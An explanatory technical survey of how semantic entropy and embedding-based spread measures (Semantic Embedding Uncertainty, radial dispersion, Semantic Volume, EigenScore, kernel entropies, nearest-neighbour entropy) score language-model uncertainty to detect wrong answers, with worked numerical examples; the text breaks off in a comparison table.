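# Embedding-based measures of disagreement and semantic entropy as signals of language-model uncertainty

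## Sampled answers, semantic entropy and sentence embeddings

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one. Researchers in uncertainty quantification look for a score, computed alongside the answer, that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. A system can use this score to decide when to decline to answer, look up the information or pass the question to a person. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times with random decoding and measure how much the resulting answers, called sampled answers, disagree.

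Disagreement in meaning is what matters, and two families of methods try to measure it. Semantic entropy, which dates from 2023, uses a second model to sort the sampled answers into groups of equal meaning, then measures how the answers spread over the groups. Embedding-based measures turn each answer into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and compute the disagreement from the vectors. Comparing vectors takes much less computation than comparing sentences, but the evidence is mixed on whether it predicts wrong answers as well.

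### Wording and meaning

A language model already supplies probabilities of its own. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of these:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the *i*-th token and $s_{<i}$ denotes the tokens before it. The obvious measure of uncertainty is the entropy of this distribution, which is calculated by multiplying each possible answer's probability by the logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and changing the sign. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across answers.

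This measure treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives the example of "London is the biggest city in the UK" and "The largest city in the UK is London". If a model gives each of these a probability of one half, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). A model that gave one half to London and one half to Birmingham would have the same entropy, although the first model names the same city every time. Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both which words to use and what is true, and the entropy adds the two together.

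Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to keep differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but merging the two Paris answers into one meaning with a probability of 0.9 gives a semantic entropy of 0.33.

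### Computing semantic entropy

The procedure starts by sampling *M* answers, usually ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. If it is too low, the answers are near copies of each other, and if it is too high, they stop making sense. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at an intermediate value of 0.5. When they raised it to 1.5 on one dataset, many answers were jumbles of words from the accompanying passage, and the grouping step described below was right in only 61% of the cases they checked by hand.

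An entailment model then compares the meanings of the answers. This classifier, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and labels the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "London is the biggest city in the UK" entails "London is in the UK", but the reverse is neutral, since a city can be in the UK without being the biggest. Two answers count as equal in meaning only if each entails the other, so this pair fails, while the two phrasings of the London answer should pass. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before each answer when they run the test, because "London" on its own is not a statement and so entails nothing.

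Entailment clustering groups answers greedily, since testing every pair is unnecessary if sameness of meaning is transitive. The first answer starts a group. The procedure tests each later answer for entailment, in both directions, against the first member of every existing group, and adds it to a group if both tests find entailment. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.

Real entailment models are not perfectly transitive, however, so the order in which answers are processed can affect the grouping. For example, a model might match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it and C ends up alone. If B comes first, all three form one group. With equal weights, the entropy is 0.64 in the first case and zero in the second. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged the problem but found, on inspecting their outputs, that it rarely made a noticeable difference.

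The last two steps are arithmetic. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and take the entropy of the totals. In the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, the weight of group $C_k$ is

$$P(C_k\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_k}\tilde p(s\mid x)}{\sum_{\text{all sampled } s}\tilde p(s\mid x)}$$

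and semantic entropy is

$$SE(x)=-\sum_k P(C_k\mid x)\,\log P(C_k\mid x).$$

The tilde marks length normalisation. A product of probabilities shrinks with every added token, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a one-token answer at 0.9 stays at 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them, so that answers don't look doubtful merely because they are long. They concede that this has had some empirical success but has little theoretical support. Because of the averaging, the weights in a group can add up to more than one, so the formula divides by the total.

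Some commercial models do not disclose token probabilities. For these there is discrete semantic entropy, which replaces the weight of a group with its share of the sampled answers. If $m_k$ of the *M* answers fall in group *k*,

$$DSE(x)=-\sum_k \frac{m_k}{M}\log\frac{m_k}{M}.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about the UK's biggest city ten times. If five answers are London and five are Birmingham, each group has a share of 0.5 and the discrete semantic entropy is 0.69. If eight are London, one is Birmingham and one is Manchester, the London group contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.18 and each single answer contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23, for a total of 0.64. Ten answers that all agree score zero, and ten that all differ score 2.30.

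The two sets get almost the same score, although the leading answer has half the votes in one and four fifths in the other. Most people would trust London much more in the second set. The scores are close because entropy measures how the answers spread over meanings, and two stray answers that also disagree with each other add a lot of spread. Counting the groups would even rank the second set as more uncertain, because it has three groups and the first has two.

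Weighting answers by their token probabilities can change the entropy. Suppose each of the eight London answers has a length-normalised probability of 0.6 and each of the two stray answers has 0.2. The London group then accounts for 4.8 of a total of 5.2, and the entropy drops from 0.64 to 0.32 because the stray answers are improbable as well as rare.

A sample of ten answers can also miss some meanings. A meaning with a probability of 0.05 fails to appear in ten draws about 60% of the time. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) approximated the true semantic entropy with the probability-weighted entropy of 100 answers and found that discrete semantic entropy is too low, on average, at the usual sample sizes.

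### Scoring an uncertainty measure

There are no reference values for a model's uncertainty, so researchers test a measure by how well it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. For each question, they take one answer from the model, typically an extra one generated at low temperature, and compare it with a reference answer to give it a correctness label of right or wrong. They compute the uncertainty score from the sampled answers.

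The standard summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect measure scores 1, and random scoring averages 0.5. Suppose four questions have uncertainty scores of 1.20, 0.69, 0.64 and 0, and the model's answers are wrong, right, wrong and right. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair with scores of 0.64 and 0.69. If those two scores were equal, the AUROC would be 0.875. Only the order of the scores matters, so the AUROC can compare measures on different scales, such as an entropy and a measure based on angles between vectors.

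A second summary, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), is closer to how people would use the scores. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* that the curve plots accuracy on the remaining answers as a system rejects more of the uncertain ones. In the same four-question example, accuracy is 0.5 with nothing rejected. It rises to 0.67 after the most uncertain answer is rejected, falls back to 0.5 after the next, and reaches 1 when a single answer is left. The average of the four values, about 0.67, approximates the area. Even a perfect ordering would have reached only 0.79, because the model got half the questions wrong. AUARC values from models of different accuracy are therefore hard to compare. Farquhar and colleagues use the same idea under the name AURAC.

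### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer without a source text, and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which were about a paragraph given to the model. An answer counted as right if it shared a long enough run of words with the reference answer. To judge entailment, they used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter network fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with entailment labels. Its output matched their manual labels on 92.7% of 300 TriviaQA samples and about 95% of 300 CoQA samples.

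With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, slightly above the 0.80 and 0.75 for length-normalised entropy without grouping. The group counts are perhaps more informative. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers fell into 1.9 groups on average when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to the full method, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

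The margins may also understate how well the method works. In a 2024 blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, disclosed that token-handling bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. OATML had also changed the formula. The 2023 estimator took a plain average of the negative log-probabilities of the answer groups, so a stray answer counted as much as the dominant one. In the Paris example, where the groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. OATML found that weighting each group by its probability worked much better.

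The 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues was larger and had a clearer result. It tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia facts, biology, real Google queries and school arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences and without supporting passages. GPT-3.5 judged entailment and GPT-4 marked the answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, with ten sampled answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The discrete version did about as well as the weighted one, so most of the gain seems to come from the grouping rather than the token probabilities.

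They also tried the discrete version on biographies written by GPT-4, whose output probabilities were not available at the time. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false, had GPT-4 write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This again detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

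Farquhar and colleagues intend semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, on one run and "KRAS G12D" on the next. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the answers form a single group and the entropy is near zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, so semantic uncertainty is low. Comparing the answers with each other, whether through embeddings or another method, cannot detect such an error because the answers do not disagree.

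### Sentence embeddings

The tool for the cheaper comparison is older than semantic entropy. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a text into a vector, its sentence embedding, in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

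The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do, and 0 if they are at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is 0.71. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. An example in the documentation of Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library, uses embeddings with 384. In that example, "The weather is lovely today" has a similarity of 0.67 with "It's so sunny outside!" and 0.10 with "He drove to the stadium". The first value is high although neither weather sentence strictly entails the other. A lovely day can be cloudy, for example. Cosine similarity is a matter of degree, with no built-in threshold above which two sentences mean the same thing.

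Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, made such encoders practical. Before that, the most accurate way to compare two sentences was to run them together through a network called BERT. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way took almost 50 million runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the day. Sentence-BERT runs once per sentence, which takes about five seconds in all, and computing the cosine similarities takes another hundredth of a second.

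Not every language network produces useful sentence embeddings. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged BERT's output vectors, the cosine similarities had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with human similarity ratings, worse than an older method that averages fixed word vectors (0.61). They raised the correlation to 0.75 by training BERT further on about a million sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment models, to which the encoder later became an alternative, are trained on the same kind of data.

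Encoding each sentence separately can lower scores, because the network can't compare the two texts word by word. On pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, the version that read both texts together and the version that encoded them separately both scored 0.76 when they had trained on the same topics. On a topic absent from training, the paired version scored 0.60 and the separate one 0.53.

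### Two complaints about entailment clustering

Grewal and colleagues object that entailment clustering is all-or-nothing. One extra correct detail can put two answers in separate groups, and the entropy then ignores how different the groups are in meaning. A split of 5 and 5 scores 0.69 whether the two groups are "1998" and "1 October 1998" or "Portugal" and "Japan". Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which a harmless difference in precision, between a date and a year, made a correct answer look like a confabulation. Cosine similarity would let near-equivalent answers add only a little to the score. But the strict rule can separate similar-looking answers when only one is right, such as "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", which differ by one letter.

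The other complaint is about computation, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of sampled answers. McCabe and colleagues, who needed 100 answers per question for some of their experiments, cut down their largest datasets partly for this reason. The complaint is weaker at ten answers. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the entailment model is small compared with the language model, and that the answers usually fall into few groups, so the greedy procedure skips most pairs. An encoder runs only once per answer, and the resulting embeddings can be compared with arithmetic. It doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate the answers, which Xia and colleagues consider the largest share for methods that compare several answers.

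## Measures of spread computed directly from embeddings

An encoder turns ten sampled answers into ten vectors. A spread measure reduces these vectors to one number without first grouping the answers. The simplest measures average the similarities or distances between the vectors. Others use determinants and eigenvalues, which also reflect how many directions the vectors spread in. Some related measures apply the same mathematics to other inputs, such as the answering model's internal states or the labels from an entailment model.

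Several examples below reuse the two sets of ten answers about the UK's biggest city. The first has five London and five Birmingham answers, and the second has eight London, one Birmingham and one Manchester. To keep the arithmetic simple, answers that name the same city have identical embeddings, and answers that name different cities have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

### Semantic Embedding Uncertainty

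Grewal and colleagues proposed Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, which is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers:

$$SEU(x)=1-\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the *i*-th answer, and *M* answers form *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten answers. The measure uses only the text of the answers and a sentence encoder, not token probabilities, so an improbable answer counts as much as a probable one.

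The score is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are all at right angles to each other. It can slightly exceed 1 if some vectors point in opposing directions. The average cosine similarity of *M* vectors cannot fall below −1/(*M* − 1), so the maximum score for ten answers is 1.11.

Grewal and colleagues contrast embedding similarity with entailment clustering using two descriptions of how heated ice melts and then boils. The entailment model did not find that the two entailed each other, but their cosine similarity was 0.893. If these were the only two sampled answers, discrete semantic entropy would be 0.69, the maximum for two answers, while Semantic Embedding Uncertainty would be 0.11.

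The measure also separates the two sets of city answers more clearly than entropy does. With five London and five Birmingham answers, 25 of the 45 pairs name different cities, so the score is 25/45 × 0.5 = 0.28. With eight London answers and one each for two other cities, only 17 pairs name different cities, and the score is 0.19. Discrete semantic entropy is 0.69 for the first set and 0.64 for the second. An average over pairs is less sensitive to the two stray answers because most pairs consist of two London answers.

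### Radial dispersion

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, compare each answer with the centre of the set instead of with every other answer. They scale each embedding to length 1, which gives $u_i$, and take the average of these vectors, the centroid $\bar u$. Their radial dispersion score is the sum of the distances from the centroid:

$$RDS(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert_1$$

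The subscript 1 stands for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The L1 distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4), for example, is 7, while the straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 5.

Other researchers use the same name for a slightly different formula. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, define the score as the mean Euclidean distance from the centroid:

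$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert_2$$

Taking the mean instead of the sum does not affect the AUROC if every question has the same number of answers, because it divides every score by the same number. The choice of distance can change the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC. Among deviations of equal Euclidean length, the L1 distance is larger for those spread across more coordinates. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their L1 lengths are 1 and 1.41. The L1 score therefore depends partly on the orientation of the encoder's axes. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the L1 distance partly because, they argue, it responds more strongly to large deviations, but both distances double when a deviation doubles.

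Both versions are 0 when all the embeddings coincide, and they grow as the embeddings move away from their centre. In the set with five London and five Birmingham answers, the London and Birmingham embeddings are 1 apart and the centroid is halfway between them, so the mean Euclidean distance to the centroid is 0.50. In the set with eight London answers and one each of two other answers, the London answers are each 0.17 from the centroid and the other two are each 0.85 from it, so the mean is 0.31.

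Radial dispersion is closely related to Semantic Embedding Uncertainty. For unit vectors, the mean of the *squared* Euclidean distances from the centroid is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert_2^2=1-\lVert\bar u\rVert_2^2=\frac{M-1}{M}\,SEU(x).$$

With ten answers, squaring the distances would thus give 0.9 times Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, so both scores would rank questions in the same order. Without squaring, a distant answer has less influence on the score.

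The basic score needs only text. Nguyen and colleagues also offer a weighted version for models that disclose token probabilities:

$$RDS_w(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\lVert u_i-\bar u_w\rVert_1,\qquad \bar u_w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,u_i$$

The weights $p_i$ are length-normalised answer probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. A more probable answer counts for more in the sum and also pulls the centroid towards itself. If each of the eight London answers has a probability of 0.6 and each stray answer has 0.2, as in the earlier entropy example, the score with Euclidean distances drops from 0.31 to 0.13.

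### Semantic Volume

A measure based on distances from the centroid does not show whether the answers differ along one direction or many. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, instead calculate the volume of the shape that the embeddings span. Two vectors of length 1 span a parallelogram. If the angle between them is θ, its area is sin θ. The same area comes from the Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between the vectors. For unit vectors, these are the cosine similarities:

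$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&\cos\theta\\ \cos\theta&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Here the determinant is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ, the square of the area. Two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a determinant of 0.19 and an area of 0.44. At a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 and the area is 0.87. The area is largest, at 1, when the vectors are at right angles.

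Three vectors span a slanted box. If their pairwise cosine similarities are *a*, *b* and *c*, the determinant is

$$\det G=1+2abc-a^2-b^2-c^2,$$

which is the square of the box's volume. Three vectors at right angles span a cube with a volume of 1. If all three similarities are 0.5, the determinant is 0.5 and the volume 0.71.

The volume can also be zero when the vectors are far apart. If two of the three answers are identical, then *a* = 1 and *b* = *c*, so the box is flat and the determinant is zero whatever the third answer is. The box is also flat when three different vectors lie in one plane, even if they are 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three vectors can point.

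For *M* answers, the determinant is the product of the *M* eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates of the vectors along one of a set of perpendicular directions. A single zero eigenvalue makes the whole product zero, and the logarithm of zero does not exist. Li and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal before taking the logarithm:

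$$SV=\log\det(\tilde V^{\top}\tilde V+\epsilon I),\qquad \epsilon=10^{-10}$$

The columns of $\tilde V$ are the embeddings after dimensionality reduction, and *I* is the identity matrix. The logarithm turns the product of the eigenvalues into a sum, so each zero eigenvalue contributes log(10⁻¹⁰), or about −23.

The constant sets how far each exact repeat lowers the score. Each repeat gives the Gram matrix another eigenvalue of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Adding a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ makes that logarithm −23, while 10⁻⁵ would make it −11.5. In an appendix to the extended version of the paper, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the constant only keeps the calculation stable, since it is negligible next to the matrix's spectral norm. But the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, and the constant mainly affects the smallest ones.

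Li and colleagues reduce the dimension of the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and keeps only the coordinates along them. In their main experiments, they sample 20 answers per question and reduce each embedding from 1,536 numbers to 20. The shortened vectors no longer all have length 1, so the entries of the Gram matrix are no longer exactly cosine similarities.

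They also use the measure to find ambiguous questions. A language model writes 20 paraphrases of the question, and a large volume suggests that the question has more than one reading. In this experiment they keep only ten dimensions of each embedding. Twenty vectors in ten dimensions always have zero volume, just as three vectors in a plane do, so the score is defined only because of the added constant. At least ten eigenvalues are zero for every question. Ten of these contribute the same −230 to every score, so they do not affect the ranking.

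Semantic Volume is computed from text alone, without labels, though Li and colleagues use 100 labelled examples to choose the threshold above which they call an answer a hallucination. Like radial dispersion, it has more than one version. Ghinassi and colleagues subtract the average embedding from each vector before computing the determinant, so their version measures spread around the centroid instead of the origin.

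### EigenScore

Before Semantic Volume, *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied a log-determinant to vectors from the answering model itself. These vectors are hidden states, which a language model computes for each token at each layer. *INSIDE* uses the hidden state of the answer's last token at the middle layer as the embedding of the whole answer. Chen and colleagues found that shallow layers and the final layer gave much worse results, and that the last token worked better than an average over all tokens.

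EigenScore does not need a separate encoder, but it requires access to the model's internal computations. Companies that sell access to their models through an API usually return only text, sometimes with token probabilities, so outsiders cannot compute EigenScore for them.

With the hidden-state vectors as the columns of a matrix *Z*, the score is

$$E(x)=\frac{1}{M}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\lambda_i,\qquad \Sigma=Z^{\top}JZ.$$

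The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of Σ + α*I*, with α = 0.001. Multiplying by *J* subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. Chen and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, and up to a constant factor it does contain the covariances between answers, treating the coordinates of the hidden states as observations. It does not measure distances from the centroid of the answers. In practice it is much like the Gram matrix in Semantic Volume. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) likewise presents such log-determinants as variants that differ in the matrix they use.

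The argument for the logarithm comes from information theory. If a random vector is normally distributed with covariance matrix *C*, its differential entropy (entropy for continuous quantities) is ½ log det *C* plus a constant. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret EigenScore as an entropy in the space of hidden states. When the answers agree, their vectors are nearly parallel and most eigenvalues are close to zero, so the average logarithm is low. Diverse answers produce more large eigenvalues and a higher score.

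The score also depends on the length of the hidden states, because the formula does not scale them to length 1. Doubling every vector multiplies each eigenvalue of Σ by four and raises the score by about log 4, or 1.39, without changing the angles between the vectors. The score can therefore vary between questions for reasons unrelated to how much the answers disagree.

Chen and colleagues combine the score with feature clipping, which limits extreme values in the model's hidden states as it generates text. They found that such values were common in the second-to-last layer and suspected that they made the model overconfident. They keep a record of that layer's hidden states for 3,000 tokens. If a new value falls in the top or bottom 0.2% for its position in the vector, they replace it with the value at that cutoff. Clipping is meant to make the model less likely to repeat the same wrong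 answer in every sample. It changes the sampled answers as well as the comparison between them, and it requires control over how the model runs.

Nguyen and colleagues describe EigenScore differently, as the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The sum and the average logarithm can disagree. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 have the same sum as 4, 1 and 1, but their logarithms add up to 2.08 for the first set and 1.39 for the second. Nguyen and colleagues also define EigenEmbed, the same trace computed from ordinary sentence embeddings. It equals the mean squared distance from the centroid, so with ten answers it is exactly 0.9 times Semantic Embedding Uncertainty. In a benchmark with a fixed number of answers and the same encoder, the two must have the same AUROC.

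### Kernel Language Entropy

A measure can capture degrees of similarity without using embeddings. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example in which semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house", because its groups are all-or-nothing. Their method keeps the entailment model but turns its labels into graded similarities and computes an entropy from those.

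An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction gets a score of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral or 0 for contradiction, and the two scores add up to the pair's weight, which ranges from 0 to 2. If the answers are "1998" and "1 October 1998", the full date entails the year but the reverse is neutral, so the weight is 1.5.

These weights define a graph in which each answer is a node and each pair has a connection of the given strength. Nikitin and colleagues then use a model of heat flow to find out how closely the graph connects the answers. If one unit of heat starts at one answer, it flows to the others, and faster along stronger connections. The heat kernel gives the amount at each node after a time *t*:

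$$K=e^{-tL},\qquad L=D-W$$

*W* is the matrix of weights, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each answer's connections. The graph Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*. The entry of *K* in row *i* and column *j* is the heat at answer *j* when the heat starts at answer *i*.

The next step divides each entry $K_{ij}$ by $M\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$. This makes every diagonal entry 1/*M*, so the eigenvalues of the new matrix are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The uncertainty score is their entropy:

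$$KLE(x)=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

Physicists use this quantity, the von Neumann entropy, to describe mixtures of quantum states. The entropy is low when one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, and it reaches its maximum, log *M*, when all the eigenvalues are equal.

For two answers whose connection has weight *w*, the eigenvalues are (1 + tanh *wt*)/2 and (1 − tanh *wt*)/2. With *t* = 0.3, two contradictory answers have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. Two answers that entail each other have eigenvalues of 0.77 and 0.23 and an entropy of 0.54. The entropy stays above zero even though these answers agree, because only part of the heat has crossed from one to the other.

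With ten answers the contrast is much larger, because there are more connections for the heat to flow along. Ten answers that all entail each other score 0.15. If five answers give the year 1998 and five give the full date, the score is 0.31. If five name Portugal and five name Japan, and the entailment model labels these as contradictions, the score is 1.37. Discrete semantic entropy gives 0, 0.69 and 0.69 in these three cases.

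The entropy depends on the time *t*. At *t* = 0, no heat has moved and every set of answers has the maximum entropy. After a very long time, the heat has spread evenly over any connected graph and the entropy is close to zero. Nikitin and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a value between these extremes. One is to try several values on labelled questions. The other, which needs no labels, is to add connections to an artificial graph one by one and avoid values of *t* for which the entropy falls too quickly.

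The heat-kernel version needs only text. Another version, called "full" in the paper, takes a weighted average of the heat kernel and a matrix built from the semantic-entropy groups and their probabilities, so it also needs token probabilities. Nikitin and colleagues also tested the Matérn kernel, which has an extra setting for smoothness, and a variant in which the nodes are groups of answers instead of single answers. None of these versions uses hidden states, but the standard version needs an entailment label for every pair in both directions, or 90 labels for ten answers, because, unlike greedy clustering, it cannot skip pairs.

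### Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy

Nikitin and colleagues named embeddings as another possible source of similarities for their method. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) replaces that method's entailment model with an encoder and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

They convert each answer to lower case, remove the punctuation and put the question in front of it, because a short answer such as a name or number means little alone. An encoder called BGE turns each combined text into a vector. The weight between two answers then depends on the distance between their vectors:

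$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This function is a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The weight is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. The method needs only text, and it computes the graph Laplacian, the heat kernel with *t* = 0.3 and the von Neumann entropy from the weights.

Sankalpana and colleagues tried bandwidths from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that 0.1 worked best. At that bandwidth, the method comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether two embeddings are nearly identical. For unit-length embeddings, the weight equals exp(−(1 − cos)/σ²), where cos is the cosine similarity and σ is the bandwidth. At σ = 0.1, a cosine similarity of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37, and 0.95 gives only 0.007. At σ = 0.7, a similarity of 0.95 would still give 0.90. Such a narrow bandwidth may be useful because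 placing the same question in front of every answer probably makes all the embeddings more alike.

The entailment graph in Kernel Language Entropy gives a weight of 1, half the maximum, to a pair that is neutral in both directions. This does not match the description by Sankalpana and colleagues, who contrast their fully connected graph with an entailment graph that has connections only where the entailment model finds entailment. With a bandwidth of 0.1, their embedding graph is probably the sparser of the two in practice, since most of its connections have a weight close to zero.

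Keeping *t* at 0.3 also raises the minimum score, because the largest possible weight is 1 instead of 2 and heat therefore flows at most half as fast. Ten identical answers score 1.30 instead of 0.15, while ten unconnected answers still score the maximum of 2.30. The higher minimum does not affect the AUROC, but thresholds from Kernel Language Entropy do not carry over, and a score above 1 does not necessarily indicate disagreement.

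### Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy

Longer answers are a problem for entropy over groups. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini answered benchmark questions in 4.1 and 4.9 words on average, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B. More words leave more room for small differences in meaning. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, average answer length and the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. If every answer is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always log *M*, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or unrelated.

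Their alternative, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, has no groups:

$$SNNE(x)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(\frac{f(s_i,s_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The function *f* is any measure of similarity between two answers, and τ is a positive number that sets the scale. For each answer, the inner sum is large if other answers are similar to it. The formula takes the logarithm of each sum, averages the logarithms and negates the result, so the score rises as the answers become less alike. The score is usually negative, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

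The exponential gives close neighbours more influence than distant ones. With τ = 0.1, an answer with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 55 times as much to the sum as one with a similarity of 0.5. With τ = 1, it contributes only 1.5 times as much. At small values of τ, the score therefore depends mainly on each answer's nearest neighbours, which gives the method its name. The method resembles older ways of estimating entropy from the distance between each data point and its nearest neighbour.

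Nguyen and colleagues use this form to reduce the effect of outliers. With ten answers, a stray answer adds almost nothing to the other answers' sums, so it affects the score mainly through its own term, which is one of ten. In Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, the same answer appears in nine of the 45 pairs, a fifth of the total.

If τ is very large, the score ranks questions by average similarity, much as Semantic Embedding Uncertainty does. If τ is very small, each answer's sum comes almost entirely from its similarity to itself and to any exact or near duplicates. The ranking then approaches that of discrete semantic entropy with duplicates grouped together, which is consistent with the paper's proof that a suitable choice of *f* reproduces semantic entropy.

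There are three options for *f*. The first is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, which makes this an embedding-based measure. The second is the score of an entailment model, which again requires comparing every pair. The third is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Word overlap requires no neural network but misses paraphrases. Nguyen and colleagues still found it a good indicator of similar meaning for very long outputs, such as summaries.

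All three options need only text. If a model's token probabilities are available, each answer's term can be weighted in proportion to its length-normalised probability instead of by 1/*M*. Neither the weighted nor the unweighted version uses hidden states.

### The same answers under different measures

The table gives the values of the measures that need only text for the two sets of city answers and for two extreme cases, ten identical answers and ten different ones. Kernel Language Entropy is computed with the heat kernel, with the assumption that answers naming different cities contradict each other. Radial dispersion is the mean Euclidean distance, Semantic Volume is the value before PCA, and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy uses cosine similarity with τ = 1. The values are comparable only within a row.

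| Measure | Ten identical | Eight, one and one | Five and five | Ten different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Semantic Embedding Uncertainty | 0 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
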